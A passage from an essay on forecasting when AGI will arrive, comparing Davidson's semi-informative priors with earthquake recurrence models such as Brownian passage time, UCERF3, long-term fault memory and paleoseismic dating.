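This result depends on having about one virtual success. With a tenth of one and p = 1/100, the failures matter a great deal, and Davidson's probability for 2036 is 2.0% instead of 8.9%. That setting would suit someone who believed in 1956 that AGI was either quite easy or extremely hard, since a few decades without it would have ruled out "quite easy". Davidson sees no grounds for this belief in the evidence his framework allows. The belief isn't absurd, though, and people who hold it can reasonably treat the long wait as strong evidence that AGI is extremely hard.

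### Weighting several priors

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Davidson spreads weight over several versions of the model and updates the weights as years pass without AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

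Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then found that leaving them fixed leads to contradictions. For example, someone might think it equally likely that a button makes a sound on half of all presses and that it never makes one. If they never revise those odds, they give each press a 25% chance of a sound, and three silent presses in a row a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But they also give a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the probability of three silent presses must be at least 50%.

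The same reasoning counts heavily against Laplace's rule. Someone who in 1956 gave equal probability to that rule and to a first-trial probability of 1/300 would now give Laplace's rule less than 2%. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson gives this as another reason for setting the rule aside.

One of the weighted possibilities is that AGI is impossible. If it starts with a weight of 20% and the rest goes to p = 1/300, 70 failures raise its weight to 24%, and including it lowers the ten-year forecast from 2.6% to 2.0%. With p = 1/10, its weight would have risen from 20% to 67% by 2020. Davidson finds such a large increase implausible and treats it as a reason to keep p below 1/20, and perhaps below 1/100. He is openly working backwards from a conclusion he rejects, adjusting inputs and outputs until he can accept both.

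### When AGI takes several steps

A model with one kind of success makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year. That can't be right if AGI needs several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Davidson therefore tries a version in which several independent tasks must all be completed, each with its own first-trial probability. To make the comparison fair, he keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%. One task with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives that figure, as do two tasks at 1/100 each.

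If AGI requires completing several tasks, its yearly chance starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. Adding tasks raises the forecast slightly, because the 100-year total is fixed and any probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. For the ten years from 2026, two tasks give 3.4% instead of 2.6%. The pattern is stronger when researchers must complete the tasks in a set order, though after about 50 years the yearly chances are still within a factor of two of the simple model's.

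All of this assumes that the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. If they know that three independent tasks are still undone after 64 years, the probability of AGI by 2036 is only 0.8%, even with a generous first-trial probability of 1/2 for each task. Because the model treats the tasks as independent, this probability is the same whether there were three tasks to begin with or 1,000 of which researchers have finished 997. Davidson regards this as a sign of how strong the independence assumption is.

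### The overall forecast

Davidson's final estimates combine calendar years, researcher-years and computing power as trial definitions, along with some weight on impossibility.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 or later |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
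| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He chose the weights by intuition. The low and high columns are fairly extreme because all the inputs in each column push the estimate in the same direction, but a reasonable person might still hold a view outside that range.

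These forecasts date from 2021 and take account of the failure to develop AGI only up to the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that if AGI has not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. The lower figure is the right one for a reader who thinks AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025.

### Objections from reviewers and readers

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed the full report. Hájek and Strasser questioned whether one can treat research as a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of success. Between them, Hájek, Strasser and Halpern also objected that the numbers were too precise and that a single probability distribution was the wrong way to express so much uncertainty.

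Halpern knew of no more serious attempt at the question and thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other, but he wouldn't have bet money on it. He expected ten clever people in a room would soon think of factors the report had missed. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first, and either would change the chance of success from then on. He also thought the forecaster should recalculate everything after a breakthrough, which the models with several steps do only in part.

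His main worry was about decisions, because a cautious person might treat a coin known to be fair differently from a coin of completely unknown bias, even though both get a probability of 1/2. Davidson replied with an example in which there are five equally credible forecasts, and only one says AGI is near. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so someone who goes by averages will not invest. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret will, because investing needlessly leaves them 1 worse off, while failing to invest when AGI is near leaves them 2 worse off. That person needs to see the five separate forecasts, which a combined figure such as 8% does not show. Davidson granted the point and said he had wanted to begin with the simplest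 version of the analysis.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* raised a more dismissive objection. The commenter could accept a series of trials as a rough model, but denied that there is a clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones. On this view the prior is "useless" rather than semi-informative. The first trial at AGI is certainly hard to identify, since nobody in 1956 was making an attempt that might have succeeded.

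The report already contains Davidson's answer, which is that the trials are only a way of producing a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and that this distribution is what matters. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives in exactly the nth year is

b/((b + n − 1)(b + n)), where b = 1/p − 1.

Here b is also the median wait, so a forecaster can read p = 1/300 as "even odds within 299 years of 1956, with a long tail", or as "a 25% chance in the first century", rather than as the probability of success on the first trial. People can debate those statements without deciding what happened in 1956.

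That answers the complaint about meaning, but one can still object to the shape of the curve. Davidson argues that any reasonable curve with the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years would give a probability for 2036 within a factor of two of his, as the multi-step models do. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and makes an exception for curves that single out the years up to 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely to bring AGI. Someone who has watched AI systems improve might well have a reason to draw such a curve, though someone who knew only the inputs to research would not. Davidson says that for some people, the most important evidence is about how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching.

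Davidson's own later work asked how quickly AI would go from fairly capable to able to do everything humans can, a question that depends on such evidence. His report uses computing power as its main variable. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says it came out two months after ChatGPT, but thinks the basic argument was in place well before then. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson described spending a morning about a year earlier trying to settle on his own probabilities of AI arriving by various dates.

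## Letting the rate rise with elapsed time, as earthquake forecasters do

Under Laplace's rule, and in most versions of Davidson's model, each year without AGI lowers the estimated probability that it will arrive in the next ten. Earthquake forecasters often raise their estimates as years pass without a major earthquake. In September 2026 the US Geological Survey (USGS) put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years at 74.1%, up from 72% in 2014. Its figure for the San Andreas fault rose from 21.9% to 25.5%, as Quarnstrom reports in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (2026). According to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the chance rose because no such earthquake had struck the area since the 2014 estimate and tectonic stress had kept building.

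AGI may also become more likely each year, because researchers build on the algorithms and hardware of earlier decades. If AGI needs a certain amount of accumulated progress, there was almost no chance of it in 1957, and failure that year was no sign that it would take centuries. The yearly chance also rises for some decades in Davidson's versions with several tasks, but in earthquake models the rise comes from a physical process that geologists can partly measure.

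### Strain on a locked fault

The two sides of a fault such as the San Andreas belong to plates that slide past each other by a few centimeters a year. Friction locks the fault, so the rock on either side bends instead. Eventually the strain overcomes the friction, the fault slips and the rock springs back. The geophysicist Harry Fielding Reid proposed this theory, known as elastic rebound, after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities* (Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues, 1999) quotes a 1910 passage in which Reid thought it probable that "a very long time will elapse before another important earthquake occurs" on the part of the San Andreas that had broken in 1906. The strain behind that rupture had probably taken about a century to accumulate.

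If Reid was right, the hazard is lowest just after a rupture and rises as the strain returns. Forecasters represent this with a renewal process. Let F(t) be the probability that the interval between two ruptures is t years or less. When T years have already passed since the last one, the probability of a rupture within the next t years is

[F(T + t) − F(T)] / [1 − F(T)].

The numerator is the probability that an interval ends between T and T + t years. Dividing by 1 − F(T), the probability that it lasts longer than T, accounts for the T years that have already passed without an event. In a Poisson process, T cancels, leaving 1 − exp(−t/μ), where μ is the mean interval. For any other F, the probability depends on the time already elapsed.

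### A noisy load that reaches a threshold

Forecasters have tried many curves for F, often because statisticians already knew their properties. Ellsworth and colleagues wanted one that followed from a physical picture. In their model, the load on a fault t years after a rupture is

Y(t) = λt + δW(t).

The first term is the steady loading from the movement of the plates. In the second, W(t) is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, and δ sets how large the random movements are. They stand for everything irregular about the fault, such as stress from nearby earthquakes, fluids moving underground and changes in the strength of the rock. The fault ruptures when Y first reaches a fixed threshold, Y_f, and the load then returns to its starting level. The time this takes has a Brownian passage time distribution, whose density is

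f(t) = √(μ/(2πα²t³)) · exp(−(t − μ)²/(2α²μt)).

The mean interval μ equals Y_f/λ, so a higher threshold or slower loading lengthens the average wait. The other parameter, the aperiodicity α = δ/√(λY_f), is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. With little noise, α is close to 0 and the fault ruptures at nearly regular intervals.

Ellsworth and colleagues estimated α for 37 series of repeated earthquakes, from tiny tremors to magnitude 9.2. The estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.44. Short records make such estimates very uncertain, and a true value of 0.5 everywhere would produce about this much scatter, so they proposed 0.5 as a provisional value for all faults. At that value, 95% of intervals are between 0.36 and 2.26 times the mean, and fewer than 1 in 400 are shorter than a quarter of the mean.

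With α = 0.5, the hazard starts at zero, passes the Poisson rate of 1/μ about halfway to the mean, and stays close to 2/μ after the mean. It levels off because of a selection effect, like the one that lowers the estimate under Laplace's rule. If a fault has still not ruptured long after its mean interval, the random part of its load has probably been low, so the total load is lower than the elapsed time suggests. Ellsworth and colleagues compare this pattern to a Poisson process that begins after a delay.

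### Thirty years on the Mojave section

Large earthquakes have broken the Mojave section of the San Andreas Fault about every 135 years on average, most recently in 1857. *A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues) compares forecasts for this section over the 30 years from 2022.

A Poisson model gives a 20% probability of a rupture in the next 30 years, from 1 − exp(−30/135). A renewal model also uses the elapsed time T, which is 165 years. Under a Brownian passage time distribution with a mean of 135 years and an aperiodicity of 0.54, 26.1% of intervals last more than 165 years and 16.8% last more than 195. The probability of another 30 years without a rupture is therefore 16.8/26.1, or 64%, so the probability of a rupture is 36%. Neely and colleagues get 34% both from the curve they fitted to the dated ruptures and from a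 lognormal curve.

In 1860, three years after the rupture, the Poisson model would also have given 20%, but the Brownian model would have given 0.4%. Accounting for elapsed time changes the forecast much more early in the cycle than once the fault is overdue. By 2022, it raises the forecast by less than a factor of two.

### California's official forecast

The USGS, the California Geological Survey and their partners produced the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, or UCERF3. Its first version used only long-run rates. In 2015, Field, Biasi and colleagues, in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, added the effect of the time since the last rupture.

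The forecasters average many models because experts disagree about the shape of the faults, how fast they slip and how the size of a rupture relates to its area, among other things. Combining these choices gives 1,440 versions of the long-run rates. There are also four options for how the probability depends on time. Three use the Brownian passage time distribution with different aperiodicities, and the fourth is a Poisson model. This brings the total to 5,760 branches, each with its own weight, and the headline forecast is their weighted average.

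| Option | Up to M 6.7 | M 6.7–7.2 | M 7.2–7.7 | Above M 7.7 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low aperiodicity | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| High | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Poisson | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

The aperiodicity falls with magnitude because a very large rupture is more likely to reset the stress on a fault, while smaller ruptures depend more on how unevenly the stress is distributed. Simulations of fault physics show the same trend. The figures apply to whole ruptures, but at a single point on a fault, where ruptures of different lengths overlap, the three options correspond to aperiodicities of about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

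Each branch includes more than 250,000 possible ruptures, many of them overlapping. For each one, Field and colleagues average the mean intervals and the elapsed times over the stretches of fault that would break. They calculate the probability as if that rupture were certain to be the next one there, then scale it down to allow for the others that might come first.

Field and colleagues give two reasons for keeping 20% of the weight on the Poisson model. First, some participants thought that nobody had verified elastic rebound for large earthquakes, which are too rare for a decisive test. Second, the renewal options give zero probability to a large rupture that immediately follows a bigger one and lies entirely within the area the bigger one broke. Field and colleagues knew of no confirmed case but thought one conceivable. They admit that using the Poisson branch this way is not strictly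 correct, because the branches are supposed to be rival accounts, only one of which is true. The weights came from an informal poll at a review meeting in January 2014. These experts had a physical theory and many dated ruptures, yet they still gave a fifth of the weight to a model in which the rate does not depend on elapsed time.

For the southern part of the Mojave section, UCERF3 gives a 23% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the 30 years from 2014. That is 1.49 times its Poisson figure, which is therefore about 15%. Neely and colleagues' Poisson figure was 20%, so some of the gap between 23% and their 34% comes from different long-run rates. Within UCERF3, too, the choice of slip rates changes the 30-year probabilities for individual stretches of fault most, and the choice among the four time options ranks only third. For the southern San Andreas as a whole, the average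 forecast is 53%, but individual branches range from 17% to 93%.

No newer official model has replaced this part of UCERF3. Field, Milner and colleagues (2024) cover the contiguous United States in *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. time‐independent earthquake rupture forecast*, but they leave out the time since the last rupture, which they plan to add. *A scientific vision and roadmap for earthquake rupture forecast developments* (Field, Hatem and colleagues, 2025), a USGS plan, still lists fully time-dependent models for the whole country as an objective. The September 2026 Bay Area figures update the 2014 estimates, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* had asked the USGS to revisit.

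### When nobody knows the date of the last rupture

Seismologists don't know when most California faults last had a large rupture, only that none has happened since adequate records began. For UCERF3, Field and colleagues date that to 1875, a compromise between group members who favored dates from about 1850 to 1900. By 2014 the open interval, the time without a recorded event, was 139 years. This is the closest seismic parallel to the 70 years without AGI.

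Field and Jordan (2015), in *Time‐dependent renewal‐model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown*, worked out how to make a forecast from such a record. The method averages over every possible date for the last rupture. If someone looks at a fault at a random moment, the chance that its last rupture was τ years ago is proportional to 1 − F(τ), the probability that an interval lasts at least that long. An open interval of T years then rules out every τ shorter than T. Rescaling what remains gives the density

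p(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / ∫_T^∞ [1 − F(u)] du, for τ of T or more.

For each possible τ, the conditional formula gives the chance of a rupture in the next t years as [F(τ + t) − F(τ)]/[1 − F(τ)]. The forecast is the average of these chances, weighted by p(τ). The factor 1 − F(τ) cancels, and the result simplifies to

∫_T^(T+t) [1 − F(u)] du ÷ ∫_T^∞ [1 − F(u)] du.

On a graph of 1 − F, this is the area under the curve from T to T + t divided by the area under the curve beyond T.

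For a fault with a mean interval of 200 years between ruptures and an aperiodicity of 0.5, a Poisson model gives a 13.9% chance of a rupture in the next 30 years. If the date of the last rupture is unknown, so that T is 0, the formula gives 15.0%. A record of 139 years without a rupture raises the chance to 26%. On a fault with a mean interval of 2,000 years, those 139 years cover only a small part of the cycle, and the formula gives 1.6%, compared with 1.5% from the Poisson model.

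The renewal forecast is a little higher than the Poisson one even without an open interval. If the forecast period is a fifth of the mean interval, two ruptures almost never fall within it, so the chance of at least one is close to 20%. A Poisson process sometimes produces two or three close together, which leaves more periods empty and lowers the chance to 18%. Field and Jordan also find that, in the renewal models forecasters typically use, accounting for the open interval can only raise the probability, because it rules out recent dates for the last rupture, after which the hazard would still be low.

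In UCERF3, starting the record in 1850 or 1900 instead of 1875 made a negligible difference compared with the other uncertainties. Ignoring the open interval made a larger difference, especially on faults that slip quickly.

An open interval can also mislead. Nobody knows when the Maacama fault in northern California last ruptured, and UCERF3 gives it a 23% chance of a large earthquake in 30 years, 1.54 times the Poisson figure. The forecast is high because the fault has a high long-run rate and has gone 139 years without a rupture. But the calculation ignores the 1906 earthquake on the neighboring San Andreas, which may have relieved some of the stress on the Maacama. In principle the Brownian model can include such outside disturbances. Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002), in *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes*, found that their effect depends strongly on when in the loading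 cycle they occur and fades with time.

### The mean that the method takes for granted

Field and Jordan's formula requires the curve F as well as an empty record of T years, and specifying F requires a mean interval and an aperiodicity. For California's faults, the mean comes from measured slip rates and from dated ruptures where geologists have found them, but there is no such source for AGI.

The formula can still apply to a first arrival. Suppose progress toward AGI began building up at an unknown date before 1956, and a forecaster starts by treating every such date as equally likely. Weighting each date by the chance of no AGI by now if the build-up began then gives the same formula. The forecaster can instead assume that the build-up started from zero in 1956 and use the ordinary conditional probability. The following are the chances of AGI within ten years of 2026, with an aperiodicity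 of 0.5.

| Assumed mean wait | Poisson | Build-up began in 1956 | Build-up began at an unknown earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 18% | 36% | 36% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 15% | 18% |
| 200 years | 4.9% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| 400 years | 2.5% | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The assumed mean affects the estimate far more than the empty record does. Raising it from 50 years to 400 cuts the last column by a factor of 12 and the column before it by more than 1,000. As with constant rates, the record is only weak evidence about which of the longer means is right. If the build-up began in 1956, the chance of 70 years without AGI is 18% with a mean of 50 years, 69% with 100 and 98% with 200.

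A hazard that rises with time can lower the forecast. If the mean wait for AGI is 200 years, counted from 1956, the forecast is less than half the Poisson figure, because only 70 of those years have passed by 2026. A forecaster who says that AGI is "due" is assuming that the mean wait is not much longer than 70 years.

Comparable technologies could supply a mean time to arrival. The ten advances on Davidson's list took a little under 80 years on average. With a mean of 80 years and a start in 1956, the Brownian model gives about a 21% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 2.6% from Davidson's central first-trial probability. Much of the difference comes from taking the list at face value, which Davidson did not do.

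The aperiodicity of 0.5 is also borrowed from earthquakes, where it is estimated from repeated ruptures. AGI has no earlier arrivals from which to estimate it. Plates also load a fault at a nearly constant rate, while spending and computing power in AI have grown enormously since 1956. If these bring AGI closer, 70 calendar years are a poor measure of progress toward it.

### Partial release and a hazard that keeps rising

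Neely and colleagues object to two features of the usual renewal models. First, the models assume that each rupture releases all the strain on the fault. Geologists find long gaps followed by clusters of earthquakes, which suggests that some ruptures release only part of it. Second, the hazard in these models levels off or declines after the mean interval, which Neely and colleagues consider unrealistic because the plates keep adding strain at the same pace. Ellsworth and colleagues had counted the leveling off as an advantage of the Brownian model, because the hazard eventually falls to zero in a lognormal model and can grow without limit in some others.

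Neely and colleagues propose an alternative called long-term fault memory. The fault is in one of N states, which stand for levels of strain. In state n, the chance of an earthquake that year is (n − 1)/(N − 1). After a year without one, the fault moves up one state. After an earthquake it drops D states, though never below state 1. In a small example with 11 states and a drop of three, a fault in state 5 has a 40% chance of an earthquake, which would take it to state 2. Otherwise it moves to state 6. Nobody can observe the state directly, so the forecaster infers it from the order and timing of past earthquakes.

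On the Mojave section, the order of the intervals between earthquakes matters. The 1812 rupture came after 304 quiet years, and the next one followed only 45 years later, in 1857. Fitted to the whole record, the model has about 12,500 states and a drop of 175, so an earthquake releases at most 175 years' worth of strain. The 1812 rupture would then have left at least 129 years' worth on the fault, so the chance of another earthquake would have been about 1% a year from the start, whereas a renewal model would have restarted it at zero.

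Neely and colleagues also tested the models using only the ruptures known up to each date. After 1812, long-term fault memory gave a 41% chance of another rupture by 1857, compared with 27% for the Poisson model and 1% each for the lognormal and Brownian models. Long-term fault memory did clearly better here, but this was only one earthquake, and it came after the longest gap in the record, where the new model differs most from the others. After the 1339 rupture, no model did noticeably better. After 1508, all of them predicted that the next earthquake would come long before 1812. Standard measures of fit to the earlier data never clearly favored one model, and Neely and colleagues accept that theirs probably does worse in other cases.

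Long-term fault memory also makes little difference to the current forecast, giving about the same probability as the renewal models for the 30 years from 2022. If the Mojave section is still quiet in 2050, long-term fault memory will give 39% for the following 30 years, and the Brownian model will give 34%. Parameter uncertainty matters more than the choice of model. For the 30 years from 2022, plausible settings of long-term fault memory give from 15% to 45%, and those of the Brownian model give from 20% to more than 80%.

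Partial release doesn't affect the first arrival of AGI, because there has been no earlier arrival to release anything. The leveling off of the Brownian model's hazard would matter much only if AGI were long overdue. Neely and colleagues point out that a Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the failure of machine parts, can make the hazard rise in a straight line, as their own model does between earthquakes. If AGI's hazard has risen this way from zero since 1956, a mean wait of 50 years gives a 38% chance of arrival within ten years, compared with 36% under the Brownian model. A mean of 100 years gives 11% instead of 15%. But if the mean were 50 years and AGI still hadn't arrived by 2106, the straight-line hazard would be over 9% a year, while the Brownian hazard would have stayed at about 4%.

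## Estimating recurrence from a few dated earthquakes

A renewal forecast needs a mean interval and an aperiodicity, but on many faults the written record contains one large rupture or none. Seismologists therefore look for evidence of older ruptures in the ground, though they rarely find many. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records*, gathered records for 93 fault segments around the world, leaving out any with fewer than five earthquakes. Even so, only 14 of the 93 had more than ten.

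### From broken layers to dates

On land, geologists dig a trench across the fault and examine the layers in its walls. A rupture breaks the layers already there, and later sediment covers the break. The earthquake therefore happened after the youngest broken layer formed and before the oldest unbroken one did. Radiocarbon dates for plant remains in those two layers give a range of possible dates for the earthquake.

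*Monte Carlo method for determining earthquake recurrence parameters from short paleoseismic catalogs* (Parsons, 2008) uses a record of eleven earthquakes at a site on the southern Hayward fault, east of San Francisco Bay. The latest was in 1868, and the earliest was between the years 190 and 550. Dividing the time from the middle of that range to 1868 by the ten intervals between earthquakes gives a mean interval of about 150 years. The spread of the intervals gives the aperiodicity.

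But the windows are so wide that the two earthquakes before 1868, dated to 1650–1790 and 1530–1740, could be anywhere from 0 to 260 years apart. If every earthquake sits in the middle of its window, the series looks regular. When Parsons let the dates vary across their windows, short intervals appeared, and he concluded that the record is probably not enough to distinguish a Poisson process from a more regular one.

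Geologists use the deposits left by undersea landslides to identify past earthquakes. Strong shaking dislodges sediment on the continental slope. The sediment flows downhill and settles on the deep seafloor as a turbidite, a layer with coarse grains at the bottom and fine ones at the top. Geologists drill cores, count the turbidites and date the sediment around them. If cores far apart contain turbidites of the same age, geologists infer that one earthquake shook the whole stretch between them.

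### Missed, merged and doubtful events

Geologists can undercount earthquakes because some leave no trace at a site, and two that strike close together in time can look like one. Suppose a fault ruptures exactly every 150 years and geologists find ten of its last eleven ruptures, missing one in the middle. They would calculate a mean interval of 167 years. One interval would also seem to last 300 years, so they would estimate an aperiodicity of about 0.3 for a perfectly regular fault. Wang and colleagues doubt that geologists systematically miss short intervals, because in historical times faults have rarely broken the surface again soon after a large earthquake.

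Geologists can also make the opposite error and count a disturbance that was not a separate earthquake. *Revised earthquake recurrence intervals in California, USA* adjusts the intervals at each of 38 trench sites for the probability that geologists have interpreted the evidence correctly.

Most of Wang and colleagues' records come from a single site on each segment. A trench records only the ruptures that reach it, and recurrence estimates can differ a lot between sites on the same fault. Using the method described below, Parsons estimates a mean recurrence interval of 172 years and an aperiodicity of 0.2 on the southern Hayward fault, but 363 years and 0.7 on the northern part. On the northern San Andreas, his mean is about 115 years at Arano Flat and 360 at Fort Ross.

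### The error from a small sample

Even a perfect record of a few earthquakes gives a poor estimate of the mean interval between them. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of an interval equals its mean, μ, so the average of n intervals has a standard error of μ/√n, or a relative error of 1/√n. The last column below gives the 95% confidence range for the true mean when the observed average is 100 years.

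| Complete intervals | Relative error | Range for the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27 to 3,950 years |
| 5 | 45% | 49 to 308 years |
| 10 | 32% | 59 to 209 years |
| 18 | 24% | 66 to 169 years |
| 100 | 10% | 83 to 123 years |

Parsons simulated short series of earthquakes using a Poisson process with a true mean interval of 150 years. Only 10–15% of the series with fewer than 25 events had an average interval within ten years of that mean.

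The mean recurrence interval is easier to estimate for faults that rupture more regularly. The relative error is α/√n, where α is the aperiodicity and n is the number of intervals, so five intervals leave an error of 22% if α is 0.5. But the forecaster has to estimate α from the same few intervals, and ten events only narrow it to between about 0.2 and 0.8.

Short records may also make faults look too regular. *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones* (Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) compared records from many regions and found that those with more events tended to have higher aperiodicity (correlation 0.59). The paper's own record, 50 turbidites from a Nepalese lake over 6,000 years, has an aperiodicity of 0.90, close to the Poisson value of 1. However, the lake registers large earthquakes from up to 200 km away. Combining many faults tends to produce a nearly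 Poisson sequence even if each fault is regular, so the lake is weak evidence about any one of them. Wang and colleagues studied individual fault segments and found fairly regular behavior on 82 of the 93.

They also removed the last earthquake from each record and tried to forecast it. Their 95% ranges contained the true date on 79 of 93 segments, fewer than the roughly 88 expected. Of the 14 failures, 13 were on segments with fewer than seven earthquakes left in the record. Poisson forecasts succeeded on 89 segments, but their ranges were twice as wide on average.

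### Trying every mean and aperiodicity

Instead of calculating one average, Parsons asks which means and aperiodicities could easily have produced the record. His procedure for the Brownian model has four steps:

1. Choose a mean, from 10 years up to ten times the observed average, and an aperiodicity between 0.01 and 0.99.
2. Draw random intervals from that distribution and string them together into an imaginary history of the fault.
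3. Keep the history only if it has exactly one earthquake in each dated window and none in between or since the last.
4. Repeat five million times, count the histories kept, and move on to the next pair.

This comes to about 16.5 billion histories per site. For each pair, the proportion of histories kept estimates the likelihood, which is the probability of the record given that pair. The tally is therefore a posterior that assumes every pair on the grid was equally probable at the start.

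On the southern Hayward fault, an aperiodicity of 0.2 fits best, producing matches about eight times as often as 0.5. The mean interval is then 172 years, with a 95% range of 140 to 190. When Parsons assumes a Poisson process instead, the range is 90 to 340 years. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from choosing a model that allows regular intervals.

Across California, the best-fitting aperiodicities run from 0.2 to 0.9, and Parsons suggests that forecasters should probably not use one value for the whole state. The estimated mean can also depend heavily on the assumed curve. For the central Garlock fault, which has six dated earthquakes, dividing the time by the number of intervals gives 1,276 years, while the Poisson tally averages 1,603 and the Brownian tally averages 729. The method also fails on the best records. At four sites with many or tightly dated earthquakes, none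 of the millions of simulated histories matched, because each additional narrow window makes a match less likely.

Parsons also reports that in his tests on simulated five-event records, simple averages were 28% too short, while the mean of his tally was only 6% too long. The 28% figure needs some caution, because the average of a fixed number of complete Poisson intervals is unbiased, however few there are. With five intervals, the median of that average is only about 7% below the true mean.

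### Using the empty ends of the record

The complete intervals in an earthquake record tend to be biased toward short ones, because a long interval is more likely to have started before the record begins or to extend past the present day. Ogata (1999), in *Estimating the hazard of rupture using uncertain occurrence times of paleoearthquakes*, therefore includes the empty stretches before the first earthquake and after the last.

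Let f be the density of the intervals and F the probability that an interval has ended by a given time. If a is the empty stretch at the start, b the one at the end, and x₁ to xₙ the complete intervals, the likelihood for a record that begins at a random moment is

[1 − F(a)]/μ × f(x₁) × … × f(xₙ) × [1 − F(b)].

The first and last factors in the likelihood can matter more than all the others. Suppose a 1,000-year record has earthquakes in years 400, 500 and 600. The two complete intervals average 100 years. But for a Poisson process with rate r, the likelihood of the whole record, including the 400 years without earthquakes at each end, is r³·exp(−1000r). This is highest at three earthquakes per 1,000 years, or a mean interval of about 333 years.

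Ogata uses a Bayesian method to handle uncertain dates. He gives each earthquake a prior distribution over its possible dates and averages the likelihood over those dates. He then finds the parameters that maximize the averaged likelihood and compares renewal models by how well they fit. He also shows how to calculate the hazard when the date of the last earthquake is uncertain.

### Cascadia, with 19 earthquakes

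The Cascadia subduction zone, where the Juan de Fuca plate slides under North America, runs about 1,000 km along the Pacific coast from northern California to Vancouver Island. Nobody has recorded a great earthquake there with instruments, but the exact date of the last one is known. Tree rings show that coastal trees died in the winter of 1699–1700, after the land sank and seawater reached them, and Japanese accounts of a tsunami date the earthquake to 26 January 1700. According to the USGS fact sheet *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025), at least 19 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more have ruptured most of the zone's length in about 10,000 years. The evidence includes sunken shorelines, tsunami sand and turbidites.

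In *Is the coast toast?* (2017), Stein, Salditch and colleagues used this record to show how much a forecast depends on which earthquakes are included and which probability model is used. The 18 intervals have a mean of 530 years and a standard deviation of 271. But the earthquakes seem to come in clusters separated by gaps of 700 to 1,000 years, and within the latest cluster, which covers 1,500 years, the mean is 326 and the standard deviation only 88. The forecast can then use either a Poisson model or one in which the probability grows with the time since the last earthquake, for which Stein and colleagues assume that intervals follow a bell curve.

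In 2017, 317 years had passed since the last earthquake. Using the whole record, the bell curve gives a 21.6% probability that an interval lasts less than 317 years and a 27.4% probability that it lasts less than 367. The probability of an earthquake in the next 50 years is therefore (27.4 − 21.6)/(100 − 21.6), or 7.4%. For the cluster, the two figures are 45.9% and 67.9%, so the probability is 41%.

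| Record | Poisson model | Time-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 intervals | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Recent cluster only | 15% | 41% |

Using the whole record, elapsed time lowers the forecast, because 317 years is well short of the 530-year mean. Using only the cluster, elapsed time nearly triples the forecast, to 41%. That is the least secure figure in the table. The cluster spans 1,500 years with a mean interval of 326 years, which implies only four or five intervals, too few to establish that it is so regular. With the same mean and an aperiodicity of 0.5, the 41% would drop to 23%. People also identified the cluster by looking at the dates, and it could be due to chance, since random sequences contain runs of short intervals too.

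A forecaster can assign probabilities both to the cluster continuing and to its being over. Suppose they gave the two equal odds just after the 1700 earthquake. If the cluster continued, the chance of 317 quiet years was 54%. If it had ended, the quiet was certain, because the next gap would last at least 700 years. The quiet therefore lowers the probability that the cluster continues to 35% by 2017, even though it makes an earthquake more likely if the cluster does continue. In that case the chance of an earthquake within the next 50 years is 41%, so the overall chance is 35% of 41%, or about 14%.

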